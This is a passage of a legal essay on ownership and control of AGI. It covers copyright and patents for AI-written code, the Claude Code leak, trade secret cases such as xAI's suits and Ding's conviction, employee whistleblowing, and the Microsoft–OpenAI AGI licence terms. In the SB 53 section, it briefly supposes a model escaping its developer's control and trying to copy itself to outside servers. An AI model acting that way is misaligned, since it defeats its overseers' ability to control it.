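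Thaler argued that the picture was a work made for hire, with the machine as the employee. The appeals court disagreed because even a work made for hire needs a human author. Ana's company therefore can't claim copyright in its model's output by treating the model as an employee.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. The court therefore didn't decide who, if anyone, is the author when an engineer directs a coding agent. The Supreme Court didn't settle that either, since refusing to take a case isn't a ruling on the law.

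In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office took the view that even detailed prompts don't make the user an author with current technology, because the model determines too much of the expression. A person can still own the copyright in what she adds, such as a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated pieces, her edits to them, or material of her own that remains visible in the result. The office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, when it registered the book as a compilation but refused protection for the individual images.

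The report gives the office's opinion, which a court could reject. Some lawyers favour a more generous rule. Marsha Gentner, whom Jahner interviewed, compares a programmer who uses AI to a photographer, who owns the copyright in a picture even though the camera produces it. The comparison is fairly convincing for a programmer who specifies each function and rewrites what she gets, but less so for one who asks for a working program and accepts the result unchanged. Chambers expects copyright to be weakest where an agent divides up the task, writes its own prompts and chooses among the results.

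Thaler also applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit held that American patent law requires an inventor to be human. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2023, and the UK Supreme Court reached a similar result under British law later that year.

People can still patent inventions they make with AI's help. The US patent office issued its current guidance in November 2025, replacing its February 2024 version. The guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention.

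Suppose Ana has a definite idea for a training method and asks an AI agent to code and test it. She is the inventor, and her rights pass to the company. Now suppose she asks a team of agents to find a cheaper way to train the model, and they propose the experiments, choose the settings and find a method that works. Chambers warns that owning the system, running it or routinely checking its results may not be enough to make someone an inventor. The method might then have no legal inventor, in which case nobody could obtain a valid patent on it.

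The company might name Ana as the inventor anyway, since an applicant doesn't generally have to tell the patent office that it used AI. But a competitor could later challenge the patent by showing that she conceived nothing, and the company's own records of what the agents did would be useful evidence.

This is already a practical problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a project isn't the legal test, and a researcher may still have had the important idea, though it could be hard to prove that she did.

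### The British exception

British law assigns an author to some works that no human wrote. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary or artistic work is the person who made the necessary arrangements for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that proposed abolishing the rule, but in September 2026 Chambers still described Britain as deeming such works to have an author.

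A company in London could argue that it made the arrangements for its AI-written code by paying for the computers and instructing the agents. It might make the same argument for weights, if a court accepted a file of numbers as a literary work. But British courts also require originality, which they usually look for in an author's free and creative choices, and it isn't clear how a work with no human creator could pass that test. A British copyright also wouldn't stop anyone from copying the code in California.

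### How much code AI writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its share was in the low single digits in February 2025. The company's engineers now each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

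Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share was 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024. Engineers approve the code before Google uses it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share of AI-generated code across the industry.

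These percentages don't show how much code lacks copyright. An engineer who accepts a suggestion for the end of a line may count as using AI-generated code, and so may one who supervises a group of agents. Approving code isn't the same as writing it, but an engineer who reviews it may also reorganise or rewrite parts of it, and copyright could cover her changes.

Ben has more to lose from these rules than his employer, which could still rely on his contract. His best claim was to the copyright in the training code he produced at weekends. If an AI agent wrote most of that code from his prompts, he may own only the parts he edited or arranged. He would also lose most of his argument that his copyright entitles him to publish the code and so end his employer's secret.

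Chloe's missing signature would also matter less if AI wrote her code, because she would have little copyright to withhold from the company. She could still claim a share in the patent if she personally conceived part of the invention.

AI-written code may also include code that belongs to someone else. A model can reproduce open-source code whose licence requires anyone who distributes a program containing it to share that program on the same terms. A lawyer quoted by Jahner says that human programmers know to avoid such code, but companies often don't know what their AI was trained on.

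### A codebase that is 90% AI-written

Imagine that the code for training Ana's model has one million lines. AI agents wrote 900,000 of them and employees wrote 100,000.

The company owns the copyright in the employees' lines as works made for hire, except for any parts that are purely functional. It also owns the copyright in creative changes that employees made to the agents' code. If Ana's team planned how the components fit together, the company might have a thin copyright in that selection and arrangement. The company could use it to stop someone from copying the whole codebase as it stands, but it wouldn't cover each AI-written component. If the agents planned the structure as well, the company might not have even this thin copyright.

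To register the code, the company would have to disclose the AI-generated parts to the Copyright Office and disclaim them. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly left out information that would have led the office to refuse it. The company would therefore need good records of who wrote what. If an engineer and an AI agent rewrote the same file twenty times, the company might struggle to identify which parts the engineer wrote.

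Trade secret protection covers all one million lines, along with the comments, failed versions and methods the code carries out. While the code stays inside the company, it makes little practical difference that AI wrote most of it. An employee who copied it would face the same trade secret and contract claims as if people had written every line.

Suppose somebody then posts the code online and thousands of people download it. The company can still sue the person who leaked it, but a court is unlikely to keep treating the code as secret in a suit against anyone else. Strangers may be free to copy most of the 900,000 lines. They can't copy the lines the employees wrote, but they can have new code written that does the same job. If a person conceived one of the methods, the leak would generally start the one-year period for filing an American patent application.

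The leak wouldn't give competitors the weights, the training data or the chips, so they would still have to pay for a training run. A leak of the weights would be worse, because anyone with enough computing power could run the AGI immediately. The company probably couldn't rely on copyright or trade secret law against people who had downloaded the public copy, although a patent on a method needed to run the model could still help.

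### The leak of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by including a file in a routine software update that led to the full code. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) counts 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, including instructions to the model and 44 finished features that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic said that human error in packaging the release caused the leak, and that no customer data had leaked (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The files didn't contain the weights of any Claude model. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

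Users quickly copied the code across GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which encourages websites to remove material promptly when someone claims to own its copyright, without a judge first checking the claim. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, or code collections. Many were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had made public on purpose. Within hours the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*).

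Claude had reportedly written about 90% of the code. The law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman notes that Anthropic's lead engineer had publicly said the tool wrote all of his recent contributions. Such statements could make it hard for Anthropic to prove human authorship in court. Tech Policy Press also sees a contrast with Bartz v. Anthropic, in which authors sued the company for training on their books. Anthropic argued for a narrower reading of copyright in that case but now needed a broad one.

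Anthropic could hardly rely on trade secret protection instead. Federal law can apply to people who use a trade secret they know they received by mistake, so the first people to find the code might have been at some risk. But Anthropic had published the file itself, and copies soon reached networks where no single takedown notice could remove them. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told Jahner that a company in this position would normally "still have copyright", but that it loses copyright if AI wrote the software.

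Takedown notices also don't prevent people from writing a new version. In the early hours after the leak, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language. Jin published the result as Claw-Code, and about 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code may be a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that needs the original owner's permission. Traditionally, two groups of engineers make a lawful substitute. One studies the original and describes what it does, and the other writes the new code without seeing the original. It isn't clear that a single AI system can keep those jobs apart.

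Anthropic could claim infringement only if Claw-Code copied something a human author had created. Jin might also have trouble owning Claw-Code, because AI wrote much of it. Bean, Kinney & Korman suggest that the original owner might have a better claim against the person who fed the code into an AI system, if doing so broke a contract or misused a trade secret. No court had ruled on these questions when Jenkins wrote on 30 April, and Claw-Code was still online.

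Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Jahner that Congress might need to create a new, limited right for AI-written software. The Copyright Office considers existing law adequate and has declined to recommend a new right for AI-generated material. Another lawyer in Jahner's article doubts that stealing code will remain worthwhile if AI can quickly write equivalent software. That may be true of ordinary code, but it applies much less to a frontier model's weights, which a rival can't reproduce without paying for training.

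## What employees may take, disclose or refuse to hand over

Secrecy protects an AGI's weights better than copyright or patents do, so a company's control of its AGI depends partly on the people who know its secrets. Ana may take the skills she has gained to a competitor, but not the company's files or secrets. Some laws protect her if she believes the AGI is dangerous and reports it to the right officials. None of them gives her a right to publish the weights, delete them or keep them from the company.

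### General skill and trade secrets

An employee who leaves keeps her general knowledge, skill and experience, even if she gained them at the company's expense. Ana can tell when a training run is going wrong and which ideas deserve an expensive test. She can use that judgement in any job, but she can't use the company's unpublished recipe for mixing training data, even if she memorised it and took no files.

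Much of what a researcher knows is harder to classify. Courts consider whether other people in the field know the information, how specific it is to one company, and whether the researcher could do her ordinary work without it. Failed experiments are difficult even if the results are secret, because Ana can't forget them and is unlikely to advise a new employer to spend millions of dollars repeating them.

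Companies tend to claim too much as trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns that keeping information about a frontier system confidential doesn't by itself make it a trade secret. The company also has to prove its own case. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial court had wrongly told jurors that the defendant, XP Power, had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

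### What counts as misappropriation

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). A company suing under it must show that it had a valid trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated the secret. Judge Rita Lin, who handled both of xAI's cases, treated acquiring, disclosing and using a secret as separate forms of misappropriation in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Acquiring a secret counts only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Disclosing or using it counts if the owner hasn't consented.

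Copying alone can therefore count as misappropriation. If Ana breaks her duty of confidence by sending the weights to her own storage account, the company can sue her before she has shown them to anybody. If she only forgot to delete old files from a home computer, she has probably broken her contract but hasn't necessarily misappropriated anything.

A court can order an employee who took secret files to return them and to pay for the company's losses and any profit she made. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. Almost no employee could pay the damages for a secret worth billions of dollars, so an order to stop using the secret matters more to the company.

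Whether someone has used a secret depends on what the secret is. In Silvaco v. Intel (2010), Intel had run a program whose source code allegedly contained Silvaco's secrets. A California appeals court held that Intel hadn't used them, because it had only the finished program and never knew what was in the source code. The court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without knowing the recipe. By that reasoning, a customer who runs a model trained with a stolen method probably doesn't use the method, but anyone who runs stolen weights is using the secret itself.

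### Moving to a competitor

Ana can resign on Friday and start work at a rival laboratory on Monday. Non-compete clauses are void under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, the same statute that defeated the claim to Alleshouse's surfing attractions. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow clauses. Since 2024, California law has also barred employers from enforcing a non-compete against someone who signed it in another state.

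A company might try to get the same result through trade secret law. In some states it can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to her old one that she will inevitably use the company's secrets. California courts reject this argument. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) traces the rule to Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), where the court reasoned that the argument would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. The DTSA similarly lets a court restrict someone's new job only on evidence that she threatens to misappropriate trade secrets, not merely because of what she knows.

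British courts do enforce non-competes if the clause protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of six months or a year for some of its British AI staff, who stayed on the payroll during that time. Six months is a long time in AI research. Later that year the British government asked for views on restricting or banning non-competes.

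British employees without a non-compete have more freedom. In Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chicken from refrigerated vans and set up a rival business using what he knew of its customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the information wasn't secret enough to be protected after he left, but a method for training an AGI probably would be.

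The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley grow because engineers carried know-how from one company to the next. If he is right, other companies may soon build their own AGI even if a California company owns the first one outright.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide this. Also on 25 July, he received $2.2 million from a share sale, two days after receiving more than $4.7 million from an earlier one. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on his last day he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

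xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of its security logs. By its account, Li admitted taking the files in two meetings, with his lawyer present, and in a handwritten statement. He agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts, but the passwords he gave them didn't include the one for the account that mattered most. He had changed that password on the day xAI first wrote to him, and his lawyer said that he no longer remembered it. xAI sued him on 28 August for breach of contract, misappropriation, fraud and breaking California's computer crime law.

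Those are xAI's allegations, and Li has denied wrongdoing. On 2 September the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order. Judge Lin ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's information. The order also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all of its information had been deleted.

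The order worked much like a non-compete while it lasted, but Lin based it on files Li had allegedly kept, not on what he knew, and Li could end the ban by deleting them. xAI had to confirm the deletion, which gave it some influence over when he could return to his profession.

Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). He was more worried that complying with it could force Li to incriminate himself. Lin let Li raise that objection separately and set the order to expire on 7 October unless she or the parties extended it.

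Lin found enough evidence for temporary protection but did not find that Li had stolen trade secrets. xAI was still suing him in June 2026, according to *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026), so whether he had misappropriated anything remained undecided. OpenAI had already withdrawn its job offer to him after the order.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI that summer, nearly all for OpenAI. xAI based its case mainly on the conduct of Li and of Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer. An OpenAI recruiter had exchanged encrypted messages with Li and sent him a link to online storage. Around the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter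 had replied "nw!" to a message whose contents xAI didn't know.

OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) says instead that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits. OpenAI added that Li never worked there, and that by xAI's own account Fraiture had deleted the code before he started. It argued that xAI's employees were free to leave and that having had access to secrets doesn't show that anyone misused them.

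Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case, so Lin didn't decide whether Li or Fraiture had taken anything. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she held that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees, but had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI told anyone to steal or that anyone used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

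An employer can be liable for what its staff do at work, even if it has forbidden them to do it. In her January notice to the parties, Lin explained that this rule was unlikely to help xAI because Li had never been an OpenAI employee and nothing suggested that Fraiture had used the code after he became one. She reasoned that if taking files when leaving a job were enough to make the new employer liable, any company that unknowingly hired someone who had done so would risk a lawsuit.

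Tishler points out that xAI's success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. The restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used his files. The order still protected xAI better than a later claim for damages would have, because it took effect before the files could reach a competitor.

xAI asked for six months to investigate before it tried again. Lin refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li had supposedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results, and wanted to know how xAI had done it for Grok 4. OpenAI had earlier denied that the presentation took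 place.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to file another complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she considered asking a candidate about past projects and working out where he would fit best a routine part of hiring. The dismissals do not entitle OpenAI to use xAI's secrets, but they do mean that to sue the new employer, a company whose engineer left with its files needs evidence about that employer as well as the engineer.

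That evidence is particularly hard to find in AI, because nobody can tell from outside which training method produced a rival's chatbot. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for indirect signs, as a court did in WeRide v. Huang (2019). A former chief executive of WeRide, a self-driving car company, had allegedly helped start a competitor using WeRide's code. An expert said that nobody could have independently developed the competitor's driving features in the ten weeks since another executive left WeRide. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where it had to be for WeRide's code to work.

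If a small company announced an AGI ten weeks after hiring Ana's colleague, a judge might draw the same conclusion. The argument would be much weaker against a leading laboratory, because it releases better models every few months anyway.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Taking trade secrets can also be a crime. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account. To avoid detection, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile he was founding one Chinese technology company and discussing a job as chief technology officer of another.

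Ding's lawyers argued that these weren't trade secrets, because thousands of Google employees could open the files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count.

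The jury found that Ding did what Li is only accused of doing. The case also suggests that a company can let many employees see a secret without losing legal protection for it, which matters for an AGI that hundreds of people work on. Ding had information that would help somebody build the machines to train a model, but he didn't have any weights. Even a thief who took an AGI's weights wouldn't own them, and the company could go to court to get them back.

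### Reporting an AGI to a regulator

Suppose Ana concludes that her latest model is an AGI and that her managers are about to release it without adequate tests. She can't keep the result from them, because her contract requires her to report what she invents and the company already has the files. Evan Brown, the Texas programmer, lost his job and his lawsuit after refusing to explain an idea that existed only in his head. California law protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal, but building an AGI isn't illegal. Ana can resign, but she must leave the files and passwords behind.

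Her safest way to raise the alarm is a confidential report to the government. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), nobody can be liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors such as Chloe have the same immunity. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files. An employer that leaves this rule out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the DTSA.

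Ana's difficulty is that the company may not have broken any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this by barring developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve anything illegal. These employees may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

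A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Ana might meet this test if she had logs of the model trying to copy itself to outside servers, but not just by showing that it outperforms people at most work.

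SB 53's special protection may not cover Ana, either, because it applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team clearly qualifies, but a researcher who trains models may not. Ben almost certainly doesn't, and Chloe isn't an employee. Ana and Ben would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law or regulation. That law can be SB 53 itself, which forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

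SB 53 protects a safety engineer from dismissal for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations. She could argue that the company can't use a trade secret claim to punish a report that California protects. She would be wise to see a lawyer before sending any files, and the immunity clearly permits her to consult one if she suspects a violation.

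In practice, a protected employee may still lose her job and have to sue for compensation, which can take years. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI or violations of law. Workers couldn't sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

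### Telling a journalist

None of these laws protects Ana if she goes to a newspaper instead. The immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, and SB 53 covers disclosures to officials and colleagues. She may tell a journalist she thinks the company is careless, but the fact that it has an AGI is probably confidential. Agreements like xAI's cover any non-public information that a competitor could use against the company. The company could fire her and sue her for breach of contract, and if she revealed a trade secret, it could also sue her for misappropriation.

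The journalist has much more protection than Ana does. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. California also makes it hard for companies to identify leakers through the press. In O'Grady v. Superior Court (2006), an appeals court stopped Apple from forcing websites that had published details of an unreleased product to reveal their sources. Apple could still search its own records for the leaker, as Ana's company would.

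British law gives journalists' sources somewhat more protection. It can protect an employee who tells a journalist about a danger to health and safety if she reasonably believes the information is true, doesn't disclose it for personal gain and acts reasonably overall. She must usually have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The rules are looser if the problem is exceptionally serious, and an employee worried about an AGI would almost certainly argue that it was.

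A company can also discourage criticism with money. An exit letter from OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity, which the employee had already earned. Anyone who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI and to keep the terms secret from nearly everyone except close family, a lawyer and financial advisers. OpenAI could take the equity back from anyone who broke the agreement. Signers could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money an agency might win on their behalf.

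Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms that May, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the requirement and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

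Former employees can therefore criticise OpenAI without risking their equity in this way. They still can't reveal its secrets, because the agreements they signed on joining remain in force. Ana could tell the public that she no longer trusts the company with a powerful model, but she couldn't show them the test results that changed her mind.

### Publishing the weights

If Ana posted the weights online because she believed no single company should control an AGI, it would be misappropriation, a breach of contract and quite possibly the federal crime of trade secret theft. The crime requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner, and she would struggle to deny that she meant other people to have the model. Her motive might reduce her sentence, but no whistleblower law covers a disclosure to the whole world.

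A court could order her, and perhaps others, to take the file down. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the right to free speech doesn't prevent a judge from ordering someone not to post a trade secret online. The secret was code for unlocking DVDs. The next year a lower court cancelled the order because so many people had copied the code that it was no longer secret. An AGI's weights would probably spread just as quickly.

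Publishing the weights wouldn't transfer ownership of them to Ana or to the people who downloaded them. But the company would lose the secrecy that made them valuable, and Ana could never repay the loss.

### Deleting the weights

If Ana thinks the AGI is too dangerous to exist, she might instead try to destroy it. Being allowed to delete files from the company's servers as part of her job doesn't mean she may delete the AGI's files. In United States v. Thomas (2017), a systems administrator at a Texas software company had deleted more than 600 files and disabled the backups over a weekend, after the company fired his friend. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for computer damage because nobody had authorised this damage.

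Ana could plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. She would have to show that the harm was imminent, that deleting the weights would prevent it, and that she had no legal alternative. The last would be the hardest to show, since she could have gone to the attorney general. A jury might sympathise if the model was already attacking a power grid, but probably not if she was worried about a release planned for next month.

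Deleting the weights might not achieve much anyway. A careful company keeps several copies and doesn't let one person erase them all. Even if Ana succeeded, the company would still have the code, the data and the chips, and her colleagues would know that the method worked. They could retrain the model without her for the cost of the computing.

### Whether employees should have a veto

Ana can legally warn people, but she can't legally stop the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak. They asked for the freedom to criticise their employers and for anonymous ways to report risks. They wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure of confidential risk information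 only if other ways of reporting had failed.

The same reasoning can support a veto over release. Employees see the test results first, and outsiders may learn of a danger only after the model is in use. The executives who decide on a release usually stand to gain from it. A warning is also of little use if the company can ignore it and the harm can't be undone. In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help another way. The rule covers only danger to the workers themselves, but supporters of a veto could argue that danger to other people should count just as much.

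The main objection to giving every employee a veto is that the most alarmed employee would, in effect, decide for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a general version of this problem the unilateralist's curse: if any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, because only one member has to misjudge the situation. Suppose 500 people can each delete an AGI's weights, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to do it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%. The same calculation applies to publishing the weights, which is a worse mistake because nobody can reverse it.

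A single insider may also have bad motives. A company that let any employee publish or destroy its model on grounds of conscience would give the same power to someone like Ding. And a careless laboratory might overtake a careful one that had lost its AGI to one worried engineer.

Requiring several employees to agree would remove most of the risk of one person acting on a mistake. If 20 of the 500 had to agree, the chance of a wrong decision would fall below one in a million, again assuming that they judge independently. The real chance would be higher, because colleagues share the same reports and rumours. Giving several employees together the right to force a short pause, while the board or a regulator looks at the evidence, still seems much safer than giving one person the right to destroy or publish the model, because a mistaken pause would delay the company by a few weeks.

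However, employees acting together won't always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and the board reinstated him within days. Many of these employees owned equity whose value depended on the company's success.

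## Licences that let another company use an AGI

When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, Microsoft had already offered to hire them. Microsoft's lawyers prepared a subsidiary for them within about a day. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed that hiring the whole team would have cost roughly $25 billion, according to GeekWire, which reviewed documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies.

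Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's models. With the licence and the staff, it could have continued OpenAI's work without owning the company or anything it had made. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told a magazine. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella, asked about the interview in court in 2026, said he had wanted customers to know they could count on Microsoft.

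Like OpenAI, a company could own an AGI's weights but be unable to stop a larger company from running them.

### What a licence gives its holder

A licence sets out which parts of the system it covers, what the holder may do with them, and when the permission ends. It may give the holder a copy of the model or only online access to it. The owner can cut off online access in seconds, but may need a court order to stop a company that runs the weights on its own servers. In 2020 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, that Microsoft had received "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", according to messages in TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). According to the same messages, OpenAI remained free to release its work itself.

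A licence can survive changes at the company that granted it. The buyer of a patent generally has to respect existing licences. If the owner goes bankrupt, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the licence holder keep using patents, copyrights and trade secrets for the rest of the term, as long as it pays the agreed royalties.

A licence gives its holder no say in what the owner builds next. Nadella testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company (Redmondmag, 2026). Microsoft could veto changes to OpenAI's structure, but that power came from its investment.

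Nor can an owner license more than it owns, so Ana's company couldn't promise anyone exclusive use of a patented method that Chloe co-owned.

### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology and would refuse if licensing it went against OpenAI's mission.

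The 36-page contract became public during the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does. OpenAI's announcement had instead described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A model that answered every expert's questions but couldn't work alone might meet that description but not the contract's definition, which required a "highly autonomous" system.

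OpenAI's board alone could decide that AGI had arrived. If it did, Microsoft could keep using the older models but would have no right to the AGI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says this was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new capabilities.

Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable model for itself. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to wait, because it needed Microsoft's money and computers to build that model. Microsoft could only lose from a declaration. The Information reports that its executives still had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

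### 2023: the $100 billion test

Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the companies added a financial test for AGI. Under the terms, which The Information reported in December 2024 and Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI didn't need to have earned that much yet.

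The board apparently kept its older power to declare AGI under the Charter's definition. Wired reported in 2025 that the board could still do this on its own, while Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had passed the profit test. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, likewise says that Microsoft could lose access to later models if the board declared AGI or if the technology reached a set level of profitability. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI.

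Musk's lawyer gave a different account at the trial, saying that the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The reports of the board's power seem more reliable, because by 2025 Microsoft was bargaining hard to remove that power.

Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board ended it sooner. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would call some impressive model an AGI to escape the contract (Fortune, 2025). Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to do this with a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' announcements that they had reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (quoted in Landymore). OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent to a new corporate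 structure, and could offer to give up some of its power to declare AGI in return.

### October 2025: a panel of experts

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built an AGI. They didn't announce who would sit on the panel, how they would choose its members or what definition of AGI it would apply. OpenAI still had to make the declaration first, so Microsoft couldn't ask the panel to rule on a model that OpenAI preferred not to call an AGI.

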